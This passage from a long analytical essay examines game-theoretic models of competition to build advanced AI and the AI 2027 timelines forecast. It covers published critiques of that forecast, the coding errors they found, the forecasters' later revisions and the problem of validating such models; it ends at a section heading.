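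Such a bargain depends on the gap between the rivals. If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard far enough behind can be persuaded to give up. If those benefits and the reward for being first are both high, a laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Stafford and Trager conclude that when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, when everyone could see the gap, a narrower one was more dangerous.

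Stafford and Trager also show that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager admit that alliances also contributed to this, so the treaty is more useful as an example of such a deal than as a test of their model.

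Root changes the structure one step at a time. The first version is a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Only the final extension, which adds accumulating risks, could create conditions for cooperation.

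Repetition had the opposite effect in the 2025 RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, where the threat of later punishment could sustain an agreement. Both results are possible because punishment works only if the injured side can retaliate, which it can't do if a weapon or first strike ends the contest. The question of whether cooperation would survive if the countries met repeatedly is therefore too vague to answer.

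The last model in such a sequence also isn't necessarily the most realistic, even though it contains the most detail. In Levins's example, a model in which plants need "nutrients" is vague but true. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium makes the model more detailed, but it now implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a race model that adds pre-emptive strikes but leaves out inspections and alliances implies that those don't matter.

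### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

Each firm chooses its speed of development, here up to a maximum of 1, while the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, while its rival's progress shrinks them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate r. This race differs greatly from the others because it has no finish line and no prize for the winner. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means moving exactly with the threshold, which carries no risk of the disaster that would end both firms' profits.

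In the simplest version, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. This example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at 0.5, so each firm's future is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of its current profit rate. If they race, their profits grow at 1, but the risk of disaster in effect adds λ to the discount rate, so the value is 1 ÷ (3 + λ − 1) = 1 ÷ (2 + λ).

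Racing is worth more than pacing forever if λ is below 0.5. A firm that races from this position gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does, so neither firm would agree to pace forever below that threshold.

The upper border comes from a different comparison, made by a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, it gives up (1 − g) × α = 1 in profit growth and avoids λ for as long as it stays ahead. It therefore prefers to race when λ is below 1.

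| Disaster rate λ | In this example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two borders | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle region has a width of (1 − g) × β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Firms that slow down together also avoid harming each other, a benefit that a firm slowing down alone doesn't get. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a risk equivalent to λ = 0.9, a leader gets 0.3448 by racing from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. A leader that expects to end up racing therefore races from the start, although two level firms would get 0.40 each if both paced. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in an assurance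 game.

Under the pacing strategy, the leader stays on the threshold and lets its rival catch up, and then both move at the threshold's speed. The strategy doesn't rely on threats, but it does depend on where the firms start. If the leader's capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under this strategy, because by pausing it would give up growth while the danger continued until safety caught up. For someone who thinks AI is already far ahead of safety research, this is a bigger concern than which of the three regions the world is in.

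Fudenberg and Koh check part of the result themselves by letting the firms use threats. Both firms pace until one breaks away, and then both race forever. As long as the risk never rises above the upper border, pacing is possible under exactly the same condition as before, and a similar condition holds for many other profit formulas. The lower border therefore doesn't depend on whether the firms can use threats.

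Another conclusion depends on the functional form of the risk. With a constant λ, both borders fall towards zero as the speed of safety research approaches the firms' maximum speed, so fast enough safety research rules out the racing equilibrium. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises linearly with the distance above the threshold, then with the same α, β and r, racing remains an equilibrium for any slope below 4, no matter how close safety research gets to full speed. This is because a racing firm then pulls ahead of safety so slowly that the risk stays low for a long time. To know whether funding safety research would stop the race, a government would need to know which form is right.

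### Hidden capabilities

In the last part of the paper, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before the other responds. Putting the example's numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still hold:

| Disaster rate λ | Longest delay (in the model's units of time) |
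|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. The model assumes that a system brings neither profit nor danger until its maker deploys it. People who worry about accidents inside a laboratory will dispute that assumption.

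This is almost the opposite of the advice to keep information secret. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once, so they can use information only to work out how much risk they need to take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can respond to what they see, so information lets them catch a rival who breaks away. The information also differs, because the teams learn how capable their rivals are and the firms learn what their rivals are doing. Real companies would learn both from the same inspection, so its overall effect depends on which matters more to them. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present, since AI companies release new models every few months and can change their plans between releases.

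### Which conclusions survive?

| Conclusion | Where it holds | Change in structure | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge | Armstrong and colleagues, if skill matters a lot or enmity is high | A small lead no longer guarantees victory (Emery and colleagues) | Public knowledge is often safer |
| Secrecy can make a race safer | Armstrong and colleagues | Firms watch each other and respond (Fudenberg and Koh) | Secrecy makes restraint harder |
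| A small gap between rivals is dangerous | Armstrong and colleagues, with public knowledge | The leader can trade knowledge for restraint (Stafford and Trager) | A gap that is too large can prevent a deal |
| Repeated rounds help cooperation | Abraham and colleagues | A different sequence of games, with wonder weapons (Root) | Repeated rounds make rivalry worse |
| Fast enough safety research rules out racing | Fudenberg and Koh, with constant risk | Risk starts at zero and rises with the distance above safety | Racing can remain an equilibrium |
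| How bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether mutual restraint is stable | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Restraint means a slower race, not a halt (Abraham and colleagues) | It does affect it |

The last row depends on what each model assumes will happen if both sides hold back. In the forum post, nobody builds superintelligence. A side considering breaking the agreement compares that outcome with a gamble between winning and catastrophe, so how bad it would be to lose to the other side doesn't affect its choice. In the RAND model, one country still develops AGI when both are careful, so each has an even chance of losing. The worse losing is, the more a country gains by improving its odds. People who argue that fear of China makes an agreement impossible are therefore assuming that the agreement would not stop the race.

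One conclusion survives all these changes. Self-interested rivals don't have to race if a disaster would harm them enough compared with what they could gain by cutting corners. This holds in the safe–unsafe race game, both RAND publications, the forum post, and Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take full precautions when cutting corners gains them little. These games vary widely. Some have a single prize and others a stream of profits, and players choose once in some games and continuously in others.

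Orzack and Sober would ask what the games share. In all of them, a reckless player risks being harmed by the disaster it causes, and the players understand the danger. If the disaster harmed only bystanders, no level of risk would persuade a purely selfish company to slow down. If the players misjudged the danger, they might race at any level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers were no more careful when the maximum risk was 0.9 than when it was 0.6. The robust result therefore applies only to rivals who know what they are risking. It refutes the claim that competition by itself makes a race inevitable, but it can't show whether today's companies and governments meet that condition.

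### A race in which only one side reacts

Structural mistakes are easy to miss in a simulation that produces precise averages. One forum writer used a Monte Carlo simulation to compare two American policies, racing China to build transformative AI and leaving its development to China. The writer scored extinction as 0 and a cautious international project as 1, and put the chance of extinction at 10% if the United States won a race, 20% if China won it, 15% if China went ahead alone and 2% under the international project. The writer also guessed how good each surviving world would be. Racing averaged 0.754 and not racing 0.722, the reverse of the ranking the writer had expected.

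Commenters disputed some of the numbers, but their best objection was to the model's structure. In the simulation, China was certain to win the race if the United States stopped. China took a few more years and was a little more cautious, but the simulation left out the possibility that China might stop because the United States had. Suppose American restraint leads China to join the international project with probability k, and that the project is worth 0.98 after its 2% risk. Restraint is then worth 0.722 + 0.258k, which is more than racing is worth once k is above about 12%. The writer had tested a similar policy and reported a threshold of 20%, but only because the test went straight from 10% to 20%.

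Another commenter questioned the list of options, suggesting that the United States could propose the project and race only if China refused. If making the offer has no downside, this policy is worth 0.754 + 0.226k, which is better than racing for any k above zero. The original comparison could not include it because it treated the choice as one country's decision rather than as a game.

### Adding time to a chain of probabilities

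A model with no rivals can have a similar problem. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, all of which must happen for a catastrophe to occur. If each step had a probability of 70%, the risk would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, replied that catastrophe might be the default, and that several things might all have to go right to prevent it. If there were six such things, each with a probability of 70%, the chance of survival would be about 12% and the risk about 88%. The two calculations differ only in whether catastrophe or survival requires all six things to happen.

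Another forum writer noticed that such a chain leaves out time. People might learn to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) before a catastrophe happens, or some other disaster might come first. The writer rebuilt the model as a race between these outcomes, using dates and probabilities from a survey of people who work on or follow AI risk, and kept the probabilities fixed at their averages so that only the structure would change. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

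The reason is mostly the spread of the survey answers. The median respondent expected any catastrophe to come between 2054 and 2057 and alignment to be solved in 2060, just too late to prevent it. But about 20% of the responses put the solution before the catastrophe, and a model that uses only the medians ignores them. The writer concluded that people who estimate AI risk had spent too much effort refining probabilities and too little on model structure.

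The fall of a third overstates how much safer humanity is in the new model, because part of the lost probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war. The new model also makes the questionable assumptions that alignment is a single discovery that removes the danger completely, and that this discovery depends only on time, not on money or talent. Carlsmith's simpler chain is too abstract to include assumptions about either point, so it is less likely to mislead on them.

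## What did outside scrutiny find in the AI 2027 forecasting model?

Few people who argue about a strategic AI model read its code. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* is the best documented exception. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through its roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the forecasters later answered point by point.

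The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It doesn't include rivals or strategic choices, but it matters to the race in AI 2027 because the scenario's later events follow from the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027.

### How the April 2025 model worked

The model's main input is METR's "time horizon". An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The simpler of the model's two methods extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other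 main forecaster, thought a month and a half would be enough.

Every simulation started with a horizon of 15 minutes, and the central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. If it is "superexponential", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

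Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, about the same as exponential growth, and left 10% for growth that slows down. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the central values give these waiting times:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

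The forecasters then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracted much more time because they assumed AI would help with AI research. Without these adjustments, Lifland's two dates would be about May 2031 and May 2028. With them, the dates are September 2028 and January 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model's successor. The assumed help from AI therefore affects the forecast about as much as the measured trend does.

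Finally, the forecasters ran a Monte Carlo simulation. With Lifland's settings, its median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and adds time for the remaining obstacles. Its median was December 2028. Lifland's personal median was 2030, later than both, because he expected the factors he had left out to cause delays.

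### A curve that reaches infinity

Under the superexponential rule, the doublings take at most 45 months in total, however many are needed, so the horizon passes any target, even a trillion years, by early 2029. When titotal wrote the rule as a formula and calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

The starting point also has little effect on the simulation's most likely date. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and that date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. At the central values, these delay Lifland's superhuman coder by only eight months under superexponential growth, compared with more than 13 years under exponential growth.

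The AI Futures Project replied in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By this rule, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the model breaks if someone starts it that low, but he thought this irrelevant because nobody had proposed doing so.

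The reply is sound, and the nanosecond test doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it shows which numbers the forecast depends on. Under superexponential growth, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time, whatever the horizon is today. The forecasters' 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so the horizon would become infinite in 25 to 90 months.

The 10% by which each doubling time shrinks also matters, and the simulation never varied it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive after 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% it would arrive after 28. Lifland gave this parameter a range in an update he released while titotal was finishing the critique.

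titotal also objected that the 15-minute starting horizon had no range. The AI Futures Project answered that adding one wouldn't change much, and the arithmetic supports them, since an AI with twice the starting horizon saves a single doubling of 4.5 months. Mowshowitz's rule for such disputes is that modellers have to justify a choice only if it affects the outcome. By that rule the 10% needed a defence and the 15 minutes didn't.

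### Why should doublings get easier?

One of the forecasters' four reasons was that companies had begun to release their models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth. If METR tested early models months after they were trained but recent ones soon after, the true trend is flatter than the measured one. Mowshowitz agreed, and Lifland withdrew the argument.

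Another reason was that horizons had recently started growing faster. But companies had just started training models to carry out long tasks on their own, which could have caused a one-time jump or a shift to a new steady growth rate. The AI Futures Project now accepts that the speed-up is weak evidence and relies on the other two arguments.

The first of these is that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. The forecasters guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks is about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings of task length, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess fits the 10% figure. titotal doubted the guess because an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long job, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and AI has fewer examples of long jobs to learn from. Lifland replied that long projects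 all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills will improve at every long task at once.

He later estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. This suggested that, by his own intuition, the curve bent too early and should bend more sharply later. He didn't consider this strong evidence, and it isn't, but estimating without seeing the implications is a good way to stop a desired result from influencing a guess.

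The last argument follows from how METR defines the horizon. A task's length is the time people need to do it, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal found infinite horizons absurd, since an AI able to do a job that takes a person a thousand years would be extraordinarily powerful. But an infinite horizon only requires the AI to do what people could do, not solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

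The argument is good, but it concerns the end of the curve. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the end, though it thinks this is unlikely. The argument does not imply that doublings were already getting 10% easier in April 2025.

### Where the code and the write-up differed

The second method, according to its write-up, fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best people between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal searched the code for this calculation and did not find it. Each forecaster had instead typed in a range by hand. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

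titotal first called this a falsehood, then found the typed-in ranges in a table in the write-up and apologised. The AI Futures Project denied having misrepresented anything, since the forecasters had used the curve to inform their estimates, but agreed that the write-up was unclear. They also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point and was partly the result of a deadline.

The S-curve depended on the highest possible score, which nobody knew. The forecasters assumed 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But the best human score was about 1.5, and if the maximum were 1.4, AI would never reach that score. The forecasters had tested only maximums that let AI match the best human, which was the result they expected. They have since added the words "within this range" to their claim.

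A graph that the team shared widely caused more confusion. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. The AI Futures Project explained that it was a sketch of the story's path, apologised, and reported another bug they had found in it. They added that the sketch showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model did, so they had understated their case when they compared new AI systems with it. Even if so, readers who wanted to check the forecast against new data were still using a curve that the model hadn't produced.

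The most serious mistake was in the adjustment for AI's help with research. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it put the pace of progress in 2022 at about 0.6 of the baseline, which implies that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. titotal blamed a badly chosen equation, but the AI Futures Project found that the cause was a programming error.

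In Lifland's settings, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. The code used a geometric average to estimate the multiplier between those points, so halfway there it was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The error greatly overstated how much AI sped up research in the years before the superhuman coder, and correcting this error alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. The forecasters admitted they would have caught it if they had run the model backwards before publishing it.

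### Six curves through the same points

METR's graph had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they reached the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
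|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in all the past data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

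titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. Mowshowitz was less impressed, because forecasters know more about AI than 11 points on a graph and can use that knowledge to choose between curves. That is true, but it means that the choice of curve, and with it most of the forecast, came from judgement and not from METR's data.

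Later data have narrowed the choice a little. No superhuman coder had appeared by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the horizons of new models were still following the fast trend that began in 2024. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

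### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. After the team addressed the problems they raised and a few it had noticed itself, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait from publication nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

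How much this matters depends on what people used the model for. Anyone who quoted the median was off by more than two years. But the scenario only required 2027 to be a plausible year, and a 30% chance is enough for that.

Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms challenge "only the price" of the scenario, meaning its dates, and leave the basic story intact. They do leave it intact, mostly because the model couldn't have tested it. A forecast of when AI becomes superhuman at coding can't show whether governments would then race or whether the AI would turn on its makers. The dates can still matter a great deal to a government, since a treaty or an inspection system that takes four years to set up would come too late if the superhuman coder arrived in two.

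### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's deeper objection was that people were making life decisions on the strength of the forecast. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs strong conceptual support or a good fit with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal offered no rival forecast and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

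The AI Futures Project answered that nobody can avoid having a view on the timing. Someone who chooses whether to go to law school without thinking about AI, for example, is in effect assuming that it will change little before the degree has paid for itself. Because people have to guess either way, the team thinks that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". A published model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal had just done.

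The forecasters' own record supports this only in part. Lifland's intuitive median of 2030 was closer to the corrected result than the model's August 2027. He had adjusted his intuition after building the model, so it wasn't quite "vibes alone", but in this case the adjustment was more reliable than the calculation. The strongest point in favour of publishing the model is that a critic could find the nine-month error, whereas nobody can test a hunch by running it backwards to 2022.

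The two sides also disagreed less about how to plan than the title of titotal's critique suggests. The AI Futures Project agreed that plans should work under extreme uncertainty, but found the advice hard to apply. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the superhuman coder's arrival date evenly over the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI researchers who expect it within three years, and these call for very different plans. titotal's six curves are a reasonable answer, because planners can check whether a plan would work if the superhuman coder came in 2027, in 2035 or never.

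One forum writer doubted that such plans always exist. Someone who wants to influence AI policy and expects AGI within a few years should probably ally with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty years should build up expertise. A compromise might do badly in both cases. The writer added that doing nothing is also a bet, and that far more people ignore AI than overreact to it. If that is right, people in policy need at least rough odds on when AGI will arrive, and a flawed model can supply those, though it can't justify treating August 2027 as a deadline.

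### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with a larger one that has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with an "automated coder" that a company would rather keep than its entire human programming staff. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it can replace the human researchers too. The third runs from there to superintelligence and beyond. A website lets readers change the parameters and see how the dates change.

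With median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the old model's superexponential case. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
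| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

Part of the first row is an assumption that nobody had noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software kept improving twice as fast forever, as though new ideas never became harder to find. Neither titotal nor the team that built the model had listed this among its faults. The team wrote that improvements to the model, such as correcting this assumption, had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

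The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of growth curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other settings, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the exponential version gave 2030.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the researcher behind METR's simpler forecasting model, objected to this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons too poorly defined for anyone to settle its value, so he built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It has two equations:

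rate of software improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power and L is the number of human researchers. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve. E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how fast f rises after that.

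The model is small enough to check by hand. To get from 50% to 99% automation, C × S has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. He assumed that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so C × S was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, going from 50% to 99% takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model adds the acceleration from automation and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

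In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa found that β and v affect the date most, and that both have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. He acknowledged that the model took only about 15 hours to build and write up, that its parameters are educated guesses, and that he couldn't test it on the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models roughly agree, since both put the automation of most AI research in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A model can therefore reach such a date without superexponential horizons, a separate theory of research taste or 25 additional parameters. This answers titotal's complaint that the complexity might have produced the result.

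The agreement is much weaker evidence that the date is right. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, copied its rough path for computing power after 2030, and took his parameter ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around. In both models, automation rises with computing power and software efficiency, and no obstacle stops it. If AI research also needs something that computing power and software efficiency don't supply, both models would be wrong. Orzack and Sober made the same objection to Levins. Kwa himself stated the shared condition, writing that reasonable models give dates before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it.

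### The dates move back

The forecasters revised their dates several times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Anthropic model, cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, though he based neither figure on a measurement.

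By August the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give 2030.

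All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have leaned towards confirming what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

The forecast dates moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone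 deliberately slows progress. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 a little below 50%.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees with the whole approach. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts implied. This is a serious problem for any method that assumes a benchmark horizon measures what a company can automate. It matters less for the November revision, which relies mainly on an estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, and Naam had little data from Anthropic.

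The return to 2027 doesn't show that the April 2025 model was right. Its code contained the error, and correcting it moved the median by nine months. The forecasters returned to that year because of an estimate made after they wrote the story. If that estimate is too high, the old calculation can't support the 2027 date in its place.

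## How can a model be tested when its subject has not happened?

titotal could find the nine-month error in the *AI 2027* forecast without knowing anything about the future, because the error was in the code. A model with flawless code can still be wrong about the world, and only evidence from outside the model can reveal that. Modellers call this kind of check validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, takes it to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use, which is a lower standard than being true.

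Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argues that nobody can show a model to be true unless it describes a closed system, one that nothing outside can affect. For example, someone may sincerely say that if it rains tomorrow, they will stay at home and revise a paper. If it rains but something unrelated to the weather calls them away, the statement turns out to be false because it didn't account for that interruption.

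### When can anyone validate a model as a predictor?

In *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, a RAND report from 1992, James Hodges and James Dewar set four conditions that a situation has to meet before anyone can validate a model as a predictor of it. A race to advanced AI fails all four. Volunteers playing the safe–unsafe race game come close to meeting them:

| Condition | A race to advanced AI | Volunteers playing the race game |
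|---|---|---|
| People can observe and measure the situation | Laboratories hide their best systems, and nobody can measure the chance of disaster | A computer records every move |
| Its structure stays the same over time | AI is starting to do the research itself, and governments keep changing the rules | The rules never change |
| It behaves the same way when things outside the model change | An election or a war could change the outcome | Mostly, though other volunteers might play differently |
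| There is plenty of data for testing predictions | The race will happen once | 173 races, and more for anyone who pays for them |

Every model leaves things out, and it can predict well only if they make little difference. A model of the moon's orbit can leave out who is president of the United States, but a model of the AI race probably can't.

When the conditions fail, a model's output has no more authority than the judgement of the person who built it, which explains the report's title. The model may still be useful. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) observed that most combat models will never be adequately validated and listed six legitimate uses for them. One is the a fortiori argument, in which the modeller sets the doubtful assumptions against a conclusion and checks whether it still holds. In the race game, restraint is stable at a maximum risk of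 0.8 even with the costliest precautions and the least favourable race length tried earlier, so that result does not depend on optimistic assumptions about either.

Although the race as a whole fails Hodges and Dewar's conditions, parts of it can still be tested.

### Checking the program and running it on the past

The easiest test is to check that the program matches its description, which sometimes takes only simple arithmetic. Fernández Domingos and Han told their volunteers that a race would last ten rounds on average, but the rule they used gives an average of 5 + 1/0.2 − 1 = 9. They noticed the mistake while analysing the data. It did little harm, and the races they observed lasted 9.56 rounds on average.

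In a backtest, the modeller gives the model only the data available at some past date and compares its forecast with what happened next. In March 2025, METR's time horizon at 50% success was about an hour. A forecaster could then have extended either the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, or the recent trend, in which it doubled every four. Over the 20 months to November 2026, the long-run trend gives about 7 hours and the recent trend about 32. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models, so the recent trend did much better.

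A backtest depends on the measurements it uses, and METR keeps having to revise these. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising the set of tasks in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the first rate gives 21-fold growth and the second gives 48-fold. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Even a cut that large would leave the November figure closer, in proportion, to 32 hours than to 7. But a backtest on these data couldn't separate two forecasts that differed by only a third.

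Modellers also know how the past turned out, so they can try twenty curves and publish the one that fits, which makes the test very hard to fail. This is one reason to give failures more weight than successes. *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (National Academies, 2007) repeats a similar argument, that evidence can invalidate a complex computer model but never truly validate it. A backtest of this kind also covers only the technology, because no earlier period contains a race to superintelligence to test the strategic part against.

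### Comparison with earlier races

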